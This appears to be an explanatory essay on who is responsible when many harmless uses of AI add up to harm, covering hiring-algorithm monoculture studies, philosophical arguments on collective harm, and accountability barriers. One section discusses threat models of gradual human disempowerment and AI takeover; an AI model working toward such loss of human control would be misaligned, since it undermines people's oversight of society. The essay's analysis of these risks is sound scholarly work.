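# Who is responsible when many harmless uses of AI add up to harm

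## What a diffuse harm is and what "responsible" can mean

A diffuse harm is one that many uncoordinated acts produce together and that is worse than the sum of the wrongs in the individual acts. Climate change and gentrification are standard examples from outside computing. Artificial intelligence (AI) lends itself to such harms because a few companies build systems that very many people and organisations use for their own ordinary purposes. Law and everyday morality usually trace damage back to somebody who did something wrong. When every contribution looks harmless, that search can fail, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about what should happen next. Some still look for someone to blame, while others prefer to set blame aside and decide who must pay for the harm or prevent it from happening again.

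### One vendor, many employers

Recruitment is one of the few areas where researchers have measured such an effect on real people. Many employers buy their applicant-screening software from the same few vendors. This creates an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Research on how this affects applicants was mostly theoretical until Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics, for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

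Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, compared with random profiles from its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications get that result. Because each position draws about 2,400 applications, recruiters are unlikely to look at the ones that aren't recommended, so the researchers count them as rejections. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session affects that person's applications to every pymetrics client during that time.

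Of the applicants who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. If each model had rejected people independently and at the average rate of 41.8%, the probability of ten rejections would be about 0.016%, so the observed rate is roughly 250 times as high. But this comparison exaggerates the gap, because some positions are more selective than others. Ten positions that each reject 70% of applicants would all reject a given person with a probability of nearly 3%, even if the models were independent. The group is also small, with only 522 people, so 4% is about 21 of them.

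Bommasani and colleagues therefore use a better baseline that uses each position's own rejection rate. For every applicant, they multiply the rejection rates of the positions that person applied to, then average the products over all applicants. For someone with ten applications, the product is in effect the chance that ten different, randomly drawn people, one per position, would all be rejected. The observed rate of total rejection exceeded this baseline at every number of applications, by far more than sampling error could explain. The estimates are also more reliable for people who made fewer applications. Nearly 36,000 people made four applications, and 10% of them got no recommendation, where the simple calculation would give 3%.

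Part of the excess could still reflect good judgement, since independent assessors would also reject weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and two fellow economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that experiment closely fitted the pattern expected from independent decisions, which suggests that the excess comes from centralised screening. But the comparison is limited because Kline's team deliberately made its fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicant quality, so their data cannot show how much of the excess came from shared mistakes and how much from correctly identifying weak candidates.

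At their request, pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models to test whether applying more widely would help. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But an applicant would have to try 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. The average person in the records had made 1.24 applications.

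Buying from different vendors may not restore independence, at least when large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, do the screening. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gave models from ten companies a vacancy and two synthetic candidates and asked which one to call back. It counted a candidate as excluded when at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models' preferences were coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The share was 5.6% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% for the same models after post-training, when developers tune them to be useful. Most of the rise came from closer agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer would want, but the rate also differed by age, at 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The profiles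 were sparse and there were no real applicants, so the figures measure how much the models agree and don't show how many people lose a job as a result.

### Does monoculture leave more people out of work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the fear of exclusion is based on a mistake. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or each use a different one. With a shared algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on down the list. With different algorithms, the ten left over will probably be different people. Even a candidate whom all 90 algorithms rank second can end up without a job if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

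This objection does not contradict the pymetrics data, which record who passed a first screen; Bommasani and colleagues never saw whom the employers hired. But it does block the step from "4% failed everywhere" to "monoculture raises unemployment". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the choice of measure. In its simulation, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, against 0.3% if the firms had judged independently. The researchers then let each firm hire one person and each applicant accept one job. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms shared a single model than when they used a mixture, although the firms missed more of the strongest candidates.

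Someone worried about exclusion might reply that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent performance, so its rankings will change. That is a fair description of a good algorithm, but it fits pymetrics poorly, because pymetrics scores people on games and keeps the results for 330 days. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument also assumes every candidate applies to every firm in a market without delays or friction. They accept that a shared ranking can shut more people out when the number of places is not fixed. Their example is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor.

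Two further objections to monoculture concern information, and here Hedden and Raghavan concede more. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms can each use a private algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the people they hire can be worse on average than if both had kept their own, because two independent judgements contain more information than one. The second objection is that sharing a system reduces exploration. If the system always picks whoever looks best on present evidence, its mistake about someone it underrates may never be discovered, whereas separate systems give that person several chances. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate algorithms did better than a single one of the same quality on both counts. A single algorithm that pooled all the separate ones didn't have this disadvantage.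 It hired better candidates than they did and was about as good at revealing who the best candidates were. Hedden and Raghavan leave open whether firms could do this pooling in practice. Without it, even on their account, firms that each sensibly choose a shared algorithm still cause a harm. It is smaller than mass exclusion, and it falls on employers as well as on good candidates whom nobody discovers.

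### Three kinds of diffuse harm

The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn gives a useful definition of harms with this structure. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023) calls a harm aggregative when it results from many distinct acts that nobody intentionally coordinated. The contributors have no shared procedure for making decisions and don't see themselves as acting together. The harm is *essentially* aggregative when it is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms attributable to each act. The individual acts can still be wrong. For example, hunters who wipe out a species for pleasure each do something wrong, but the extinction is worse than their separate wrongs combined.

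The pymetrics records also contain a more ordinary harm. At about 11% of the positions with enough data to test, the model recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group, which is the usual warning sign in American discrimination law. An investigator can take that up with a particular employer about a particular job, but no single employer or job accounts for an applicant's tenth rejection in a row.

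Kahn distinguishes three kinds of case. In a *threshold* case, the acts together push some quantity past the level where harm begins. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of a recruitment platform that ranks candidates by how recruiters respond to them. A few recruiters merely happen to scroll past a candidate's profile, the ranking algorithm treats this as a sign of low quality, and the candidate disappears from the search results.

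In an *insignificant difference* case there is no such level. Each act changes the underlying quantity too little to matter morally, but many such acts together matter a great deal. The classic example is Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, who each raise a victim's electric current imperceptibly. Philosophers dispute whether any real case fits, but AI-assisted writing is a candidate. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do. One person asking a chatbot for a plot doesn't noticeably reduce the variety of stories in the world, but if most writers do it, that variety may shrink.

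In *compound* cases, the harm requires several different factors. In the hiring monoculture, for example, a vendor reuses game results, employers buy from that vendor, recruiters ignore whoever lacks a recommendation, and applicants try only a few places. If any one of these practices stopped, total rejection would become much rarer, whereas removing one employer would still leave a person who had ten rejections with nine.

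Kahn finds that in such cases nobody has backward-looking responsibility for the whole outcome, and that if every contribution was permissible, it is unclear who had any forward-looking duty to act differently.

### Five senses of "responsible"

Much of the confusion about such cases comes from the word "responsible". Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart distinguish five senses of it in their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises. Three concern what has already happened, and two concern what is still to come.

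| Sense | Meaning | Looks | A question from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | Being a fair target of blame | Back | Did anyone at the vendor or an employer act badly? |
| Accountability | An obligation to explain and justify one's part to others, who may judge and sanction | Back | Can an applicant demand reasons, and from whom? |
| Liability | An obligation to repair or compensate | Back | Does anyone owe money for months without work? |
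| Obligation | A duty to see to it that something happens or does not happen | Forward | Who must watch for people whom every client turns away? |
| Virtue | A readiness to take on such duties unasked, and to use judgement about them | Forward | Would a vendor look for those people of its own accord? |

A person can be responsible in one sense but not another because the senses require different amounts of control, as van de Poel and Sand (2023) explain in *Responsibility beyond Control*. Blame requires the most. The act must come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend on the act in the right way. Diffuse harms make the second condition hard to meet. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. If any one of them had stayed home, the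 lake would still have been poisoned, so on a strict test none of them controlled the outcome. Van de Poel and Sand think that conclusion is wrong and propose a weaker test that requires only that the act would have made a difference in at least one possible scenario. All three people satisfy this test, but so would nearly every employer that ever bought a popular screening tool, and van de Poel and Sand acknowledge that the test may be too weak.

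Holding someone accountable requires only a reasonable suspicion that they were in control. If someone slaps you, you may ask why, even if it turns out they had a seizure. Liability is more contested. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tied moral liability to blame, whereas Tony Honoré held that causing the damage can be enough. Forward-looking responsibility, listed in the table as obligation, requires no control over past events. Van de Poel and Sand adopt Robert Goodin's description, in which the responsible party makes sure a process is under way to bring about the result, checks on it from time to time, and steps in when it falters. Someone can do all this and still not get the result, without having neglected the duty. In the hiring case, each employer sees only its own applicants, while the vendor, pymetrics, can follow the same person from client to client. Pymetrics can therefore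 notice when someone is rejected by every client, which no employer can do, whether or not anyone at pymetrics deserves blame.

### Many makers and many users

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define it as a situation in which one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any of the individuals. They apply the definition separately to each of the five senses of responsibility, so a case may be a many-hands problem about blame but not about compensation.

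Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that more of the blame for an organisation's harms can be traced to individuals than its members like to admit. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because anyone who accepts it from one official must accept it from all the others, which leaves nobody responsible. Even so, the damage from an oil spill or a banking collapse exceeds the sum of the individual faults, even after investigators have assigned everyone their share. He proposes appointing independent, well-informed overseers with a duty to monitor the organisation's structure and get its defects corrected, so that somebody can be held to account after the next disaster.

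That remedy suits the many makers of one AI system. The people who collect the data, train the model, test it and sell it may work in different departments or companies, but contracts and chains of command connect them, and some of them have the authority to change how the work is done. Helen Nissenbaum, who later listed the problem of many hands among the barriers to accountability in computing, was also writing chiefly about makers. Independent users whose acts combine, however, have no hierarchy to redesign and mostly do not know of each other.

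Van de Poel and his co-authors have a category that might cover some of them, the "occasional collection", which is a group of people who have no common aim but can reasonably be expected to organise to avert a harm. The 156 clients of pymetrics could perhaps meet that standard, since they are identifiable firms with the same supplier. Millions of people who consult a chatbot at home could hardly do so. If they can't reasonably be expected to organise, there is no collective to hold responsible, and their case falls outside the definition of the many-hands problem even though the harm is still diffuse.

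A *developer* builds an AI model or system, a *deployer* puts it to work in an organisation or product, and a *user* operates or consults it. In the hiring case, pymetrics is the developer, the employers are deployers, and the recruiters who read the recommendations are users. The roles overlap a little even here, because each employer helped make its model by choosing the employees whose game results trained it. The applicants hold none of the three roles, although they supply the data and are affected by the result.

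## Whether anyone does wrong when no single use does harm

A short argument supports the view that nobody is to blame for a diffuse harm:

1. An act is wrong for its effects only if it makes a difference to what happens.
2. No single use of the system makes a difference to the harm.
3. So no single use is wrong for its effects.

Under this argument, a use could still be wrong for another reason, such as breaking a promise. The argument also doesn't excuse a company that can change how the whole system works, as pymetrics could in the hiring study, because that company does make a difference. But it seems to excuse most recruiters and almost everyone who consults a chatbot.

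Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers makes the argument hard to accept. In Julia Nefsky's version, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a machine with a thousand settings runs electric current through a victim, and each of a thousand people turns the dial up by one. The victim cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, but the last setting causes agony. Every torturer can point out that the pain would have been just as bad without his own turn of the dial. If the torturers still act wrongly, at least one of the argument's premises is false.

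Gunnar Björnsson's lake case challenges the argument in another way. Three people each put a dose of pollutant into a lake, and any two doses are enough to poison it. Each dose is big enough to matter, but any one is redundant once the other two are in the water. The torturers' acts, by contrast, seem too small to make a difference, so a reply that deals with one case may fail in the other.

Nefsky sorts the replies into two groups. Some philosophers argue that single acts do make a difference. Others accept that single acts make no difference but argue that people still have a reason to act otherwise.

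### A small chance of a large harm

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) belongs to the first family. Its main example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many crates he orders. If 67 people buy a chicken today, he orders two crates, just as he would have for 66. But if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, he would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of the buyers had not bought a chicken.

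A customer who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to such a total. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25, or the suffering of one chicken, just as if the butcher ordered a replacement for every bird he sold. The size of the crate doesn't change this, since a larger crate makes her purchase less likely to matter but increases the harm if it does. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the customer's pleasure in eating it, and concludes that she shouldn't buy it, even though her purchase will probably have no effect.

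This reasoning depends on the customer not knowing how many others will buy. If she knew that exactly 66 other people would, she would know that her own purchase could not hurt any chicken, and Kagan accepts that he would then have no objection to it. The same is true of the lake. If each of the other two people is as likely as not to pour, the chance that exactly one of them does is one half, so a third person who pours has an even chance of being the one who ruins the lake. If she knows that both of them will pour, she knows that her dose will do no further damage.

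### When each use is worth it and the total is not

An expected cost does not by itself make an act wrong, because the act may also do some good. Suppose that pouring waste into the lake saves each of the three people $10, and that the clean lake is worth $100. Each person thinks there is a 95% chance that any given one of the others will pour. A person's own dose matters only if exactly one of the others pours, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The expected damage from pouring is therefore $9.50, less than the $10 saved. All three can justify pouring on this basis, and together they destroy a lake worth $100 to save $30.

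Kagan's formula divides the total harm and the total benefit evenly among the acts, so if the total is bad, each act is bad too. But when acts are redundant, one more of them adds less harm than the average. This is awkward for anyone who relies on expected harm alone, because in a case like the lake, once a harmful habit is nearly universal, the argument against joining in gets weaker as the habit spreads further.

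The case can be weaker still when someone else would do the harm anyway, as Nikhil Venkatesh (2023) argues in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. John Broome had estimated the expected harm of going for a drive in a large car at about one dollar, and many drivers would think the trip worth that. Venkatesh thinks even this is too high. Under a scheme that caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits, fuel that one person doesn't burn frees a permit for somebody else. In the extreme case, which he takes from Bernard Williams, a chemist called George is offered a job in weapons research that another scientist will certainly take if he refuses. The work has large effects, but George's acceptance changes none of them, so the expected harm of accepting is zero.

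Thompson points out that this excuse would clear everybody. That is a good reason to distrust it, but it does not explain what George's refusal would achieve. Venkatesh thinks the problem is unsolved for anyone who judges acts by the difference they make.

The effect of abstaining from AI depends largely on whether a competitor will use it instead. If a novelist stops asking a chatbot for plots, nobody else starts asking in her place, so her choice has its full effect, however small. But a company that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that does.

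### Harms without a trigger

Kagan's calculation requires that at least one act in the series could change something that matters. Nefsky thinks that some harms and benefits come from a series with no such act. In another of Parfit's cases, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will share the water equally among ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. One more pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, and it is hard to believe that a drop could ever relieve anyone's thirst, however much the others have given.

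Kagan replies that such cases are impossible. Suppose someone asks the torturers' victim at every setting whether he is in pain. He says no at zero and yes at a thousand. If no setting felt different from the one before, his answer could never change. So at least one turn of the dial must make a felt difference, though it may be slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next.

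This resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing all of them does. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky answers that everyone has to confront the paradox, and that Kagan can't use it as a refutation. She holds that any thresholds in these cases are too vague for a single drop to cross.

Kagan's argument seems stronger where the harm comes in units. An applicant either gets an interview or does not, so at some point one more employer's decision deprives a particular person of an interview. Nefsky's doubt is harder to dismiss for a gradual loss of variety in fiction, which has no obvious unit. But even a real threshold may give people little reason to hold back. Venkatesh notes that we are often fairly sure that our own act won't cross one, or that crossing it would matter very little.

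### Acting as part of a group

The other replies start from what people do together. Parfit proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what makes any one person's act part of that set. If a torturer's turn of the dial makes no difference to the pain, he can say that the harmful set consists of the other 999 turns.

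Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, argues that people act together when each intends to do their part in a common project, and that everyone who does so is answerable for what the project causes. If two friends go on a picnic and one of them spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other owes the gardener something too, perhaps an apology. But the second friend did nothing wrong, so someone can be answerable in this sense without being to blame. Kutz could reply that the torturers, unlike the friends, can see the harm coming. Even then, his account doesn't cover most diffuse harms, as he recognises. The torturers have joined in torturing someone, but drivers aren't working together to warm the planet, nor are employers who buy the same software working together to shut anybody out.

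Van de Poel and Sand propose a weaker test of control, which people can pass without having a joint project. All three people at the lake pass it, because each person's dose would determine whether harm occurred if only one of the others poured.

The test does not settle the case of the torturers. Every torturer passes it if Kagan is right that there is some setting at which one more turn hurts, and fails it if Nefsky is right that no such setting exists. The test also concerns only control, but blame requires knowledge too. Someone who could not have known that the substance was poisonous would not be to blame for the lake.

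### Duties to hold back and to organise

Iris Marion Young set blame aside in her study of the global clothing industry, where each firm in the supply chain believes it can't treat workers better without losing business. She concluded that the people whose actions sustain such an arrangement share a forward-looking responsibility to change it through politics. Kahn agrees about the remedy but thinks that sharing the responsibility could lead us to judge a person by whether a result comes about, even when it depends on the cooperation of many others. Kahn therefore looks for duties that an individual can carry out whatever the others do.

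She compares possible rules by asking how they would work in a society where most people, but not all, follow them. Parfit suggests that only the smallest group able to prevent the harm has to hold back. In Kahn's example, 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any amount of all three produces a gas that kills six people. Parfit's rule would require only the 20 who release A to stop. If even one of them ignored it, the six people would still die. The rule is also unfair, because the other 70 may continue although they stand in much the same relation to the harm. And it cannot be applied where, as with the torturers, no definite number of people makes the difference.

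Kahn prefers a rule based on Nefsky's later work. People should refrain from a kind of act if it could be part of what causes a serious harm, if it is still open whether the harm will happen, and if enough people refraining could help prevent it. This rule would restrain all 90 people at the lake, so it still works if some of them disobey. It is also more demanding, and Kahn allows exceptions for people with a strong need, such as disabled drivers in a city that keeps petrol cars out of its centre.

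Kahn treats restraint as only a stopgap. In her account, the main duty is to help create or reform a body, usually a government, that can prevent the harm reliably and share the burden fairly. Such a body can set one rule where individuals might follow different ones, and it can assure each person that others will comply. The duty begins with finding out what would work, and might then mean joining a party, petitioning a government or founding an organisation, and adjusting one's efforts to what others do. Kahn leaves open whether the duty falls mainly on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it or those best able to organise.

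*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a small example of what organising can add. Three factories stand among three lakes, and each must dump its waste into one of the two lakes it borders. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die. The factories choose one after another, and none can guarantee at the outset that all the fish will survive. If one company takes over the second and third factories, it can wait for the first to choose and then use the two remaining lakes. Merging the first two would not help, because the third could still dump its waste into a lake that one of them had used. Whether a merger helps therefore depends on who combines, and in this case the merged company has to control the later moves.

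### A slow loss of human control

The largest harm anyone attributes to many harmless uses of AI is a gradual and permanent loss of human influence over society. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, when a system fails or a person abuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural risk*, in which AI changes the situation and incentives people face, so that harm can follow without any malfunction or abuse. Each person in such a situation could still act differently but would bear the burden alone. A government, or several governments together, could change the incentives for everyone and spread that burden.

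Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 classification of large-scale AI risks has a separate category for harm that no one is clearly responsible for. In one of their stories, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), companies automate their internal work to act faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies for the same reason. Eventually these companies supply one another in a closed loop and have no commercial reason to protect people. Any company could have stayed out, but it would have been slower and lost trading partners. Governments could have slowed all the companies together, but in the story people never agree on when or by how much.

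Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a very powerful AI with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. These disruptions include manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and disinformation. Many of them are wrong in themselves, and the people behind them would lose only an unfair advantage by stopping. The no-difference argument therefore does little to excuse them, although the collapse would still be far worse than the sum of their wrongs. Blaming the whole collapse on whoever supplied the final shock would also be arbitrary.

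The account by Kulveit and colleagues fits the argument much better, because almost every step in it is legal and sensible. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse an order. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, employers and governments will replace people one task at a time, and ordinary people will gradually lose the influence that came from being needed.

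The usual safeguards might not hold, because each of these systems affects the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying. If people lose their wages and live on state support, the state no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. None of this requires an AI that seeks power or disobeys its instructions.

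A single company that acts otherwise might not survive, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. They think countries face the same problem. If a state gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. They propose limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures, but they warn that the more value people give up under a limit, the more reason they have to evade it.

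An expected-cost calculation gives no clear answer here. The stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of making the difference would matter a great deal, but a company that would certainly be replaced if it held back has no such chance. Kahn's duty to organise is easier to apply, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a competitive advantage alone. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have an incentive to resist regulation for the sake of future profits. Under Kahn's duty, doing so looks worse than adopting AI. A company that resists regulation can't excuse its automation by saying that competition forces it, because it is opposing the kind of common rule that could ease that pressure on every company.

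### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as passive. He thinks they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that slows a trend down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and that Europe, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that a single worldwide slide is unlikely. Fear of advanced AI could itself cause a "social singularity", his term for an upheaval that redirects the technology before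 it arrives.

The 2025 paper already contains part of a reply. Kulveit and colleagues consider attempts to use the state or culture to restrain the economy, and argue that these may only move the problem elsewhere. They also expect protest to lose its force as governments need fewer workers and soldiers and acquire better surveillance. Jedlička thinks they pass over open conflict too quickly, but his own examples give his case mixed support. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that an uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt.

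His criticism weakens the forecast more than the mechanism, since people can be under pressure to automate and still resist it. It also matters for the duties that Kahn describes. If the loss of control were inevitable, nobody would have a duty of restraint, because holding back could not help, but that excuse fails if resistance can change the outcome. According to Kulveit and colleagues, resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and states still depend on human work, so people have the most power to organise while the harm is still only a prediction.

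## Who should answer among developers, deployers and users

A duty to organise applies to harms that may still come. After a harm has happened, its victims want an explanation, and with AI they often can't tell whom to ask. Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in 1996, when most software still followed rules that programmers had written by hand. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty act, such as a reckless or negligent one. In her view, accountability means that people step forward to answer for the harms they are to blame for. She expected accountability to become rarer as computers took over work from people, and she named four barriers to it.

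### Nissenbaum's four barriers

One barrier is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to find out who caused the harm. Nissenbaum had in mind the managers, programmers, outside software suppliers and hardware makers who work on a single system. Machine learning adds more contributors. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a reappraisal that Nissenbaum co-wrote, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) describe how one group defines the task and collects the data, another chooses the type of model, others train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and another monitors it in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow at a later stage. Developers also often start from a model that another company has trained, which is itself the work of many people. If that company never made clear what its model was suitable for, it may share the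 blame for a bad use of it. Cooper and colleagues think the technical problem of tracing such harms is solvable.

"Bugs" are a barrier to holding anyone responsible because, if everyone accepts that software will always contain errors, no particular error seems to be anyone's fault. Better tools have made some errors avoidable, so programmers who still make them look careless. Machine learning has made errors easier to excuse, because a statistical model will always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised. The developers can describe every missed tumour as one of the expected 6%. If the system does much worse, they can still call the failure a bug, even when the real cause was negligence.

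People can also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes harm but intends nothing. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, similarly exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Companies have tried this excuse anyway. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, recount how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812.

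Blaming the mathematics is a less obvious version of the same excuse. A developer may treat the 6% error rate as a natural property of the cancer detector, although people decided that 94% accuracy was good enough. Cooper and colleagues warn that developers may also attribute a missed tumour to randomness, because training the same model on the same data in a different order can noticeably change how well it detects tumours.

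The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. AI companies have also refused independent audits by claiming that their systems are trade secrets. Some blame users for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear or misleading, as in Cooper and colleagues' example of accidents involving Tesla's "AutoPilot".

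None of these barriers is permanent. Many computer scientists traced discrimination by algorithms to biased training data and developed methods to reduce it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable property of statistics. People now expect developers to use such methods.

### When every system works as intended

Cooper and colleagues want accountability to depend less on whether guilty people step forward. They draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a *forum*, which can be a court, a regulator, a journalist or anyone else to whom the actor owes an explanation. Cooper and colleagues derive four questions from this description, the last of which is what the actor owes the forum. All four are easy to answer in the Air Canada case, but they are much harder to answer if chatbots gradually make fiction less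 varied by giving many writers similar plots.

| Question | An airline's chatbot gives wrong advice | Chatbots make fiction less varied |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | The airline | Possibly developers, publishers and writers |
| For what? | One false statement about a fare | A change that no single book reveals |
| To whom? | The passenger, through a tribunal | Readers in general |
| Under which circumstances? | The airline must answer the claim and pay if it loses | No forum has a clear right to demand an explanation |

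Medsker and Virmani observe that Moffatt had an identifiable loss with a simple cause, and a competent tribunal to hear his claim. Readers who miss out on more original novels have none of these.

Suppose that the loss of variety is real and that every chatbot works as intended, giving each writer a plot she is happy with. Nobody can then use bugs as an excuse. Many hands are still involved, but better tracing would not help much, since even a complete record would contain no faulty act. Causation is less of an obstacle than it seems. Porter and colleagues recommend a test from legal theory that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. All three polluters of the lake pass this test, because each dose is a necessary part of a pair that is enough to poison it. Many writers and developers might pass it too, but Feinberg's account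 also requires fault, which is missing here.

Developers can also still use the mathematical excuse. A developer can show that its model meets every target for the quality of individual answers, but it chose those targets, and none of them measures variety across users. Ownership without liability may be the most serious barrier, because the harm shows up only in the combined records of many users, which a company can keep to itself. In the hiring case, researchers had to obtain the vendor's records before they could measure how often applicants failed everywhere.

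Where blame is hard to assign, Cooper and colleagues recommend *strict liability*, a legal rule that makes someone pay for a harm without proof of fault. They would apply it to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which would encourage that party to take great care and would compensate victims for losses that otherwise look like bad luck. This would help a patient whose tumour the system missed. It would help readers less, because anyone claiming compensation must still show that they suffered a loss courts recognise.

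### Harm that nobody could predict

People often confuse the problem of many hands with another problem, the *responsibility gap*. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced this term in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
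3. So a learning machine can do harm for which it is fair to blame nobody.

When many people contribute to a harm, there are too many candidates for blame, whereas Matthias's argument could apply to a single inventor whose robot learns something dangerous. Diffuse harm can also come from machines that behave predictably. The models in the hiring study scored applicants as their maker had designed them to, so the responsibility gap does not explain why nobody seems to be at fault for an applicant's tenth rejection.

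The second premise may excuse even the inventor less than it seems to. She might know that her robot is likely to learn some harmful act without being able to predict which one, and releasing it would then be reckless. Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a technological gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Peter Königs asks believers in the gap to specify when it occurs, and doubts that it would have the bad consequences they fear. John Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome, because leaving a choice to a machine could spare a person a heavy burden when every option is tragic, as when doctors must decide which patient gets the last available bed. His point has little bearing on diffuse harms, since none of the contributors faces a tragic choice.

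*Uncovering the gap* (2025) treats the responsibility gap as an old problem under a new name. It argues that the gap reduces to the problem of many hands if we look for responsible individuals, and that otherwise we have to accept that collectives can be responsible. This fits the AI industry fairly well, because almost every learning system has many makers, and a company might be responsible for a system that none of its employees could control. But if an inventor built and trained a robot alone, Matthias's problem would still arise, with no one else to share the blame. The two problems usually occur together, but they have different remedies. Better records of who did what can help with the problem of many hands, whereas only more predictable machines, or a decision not to release unpredictable ones, can remove the gap itself.

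### Blaming the person closest to the machine

When responsibility is unclear, it often falls on whoever was operating the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

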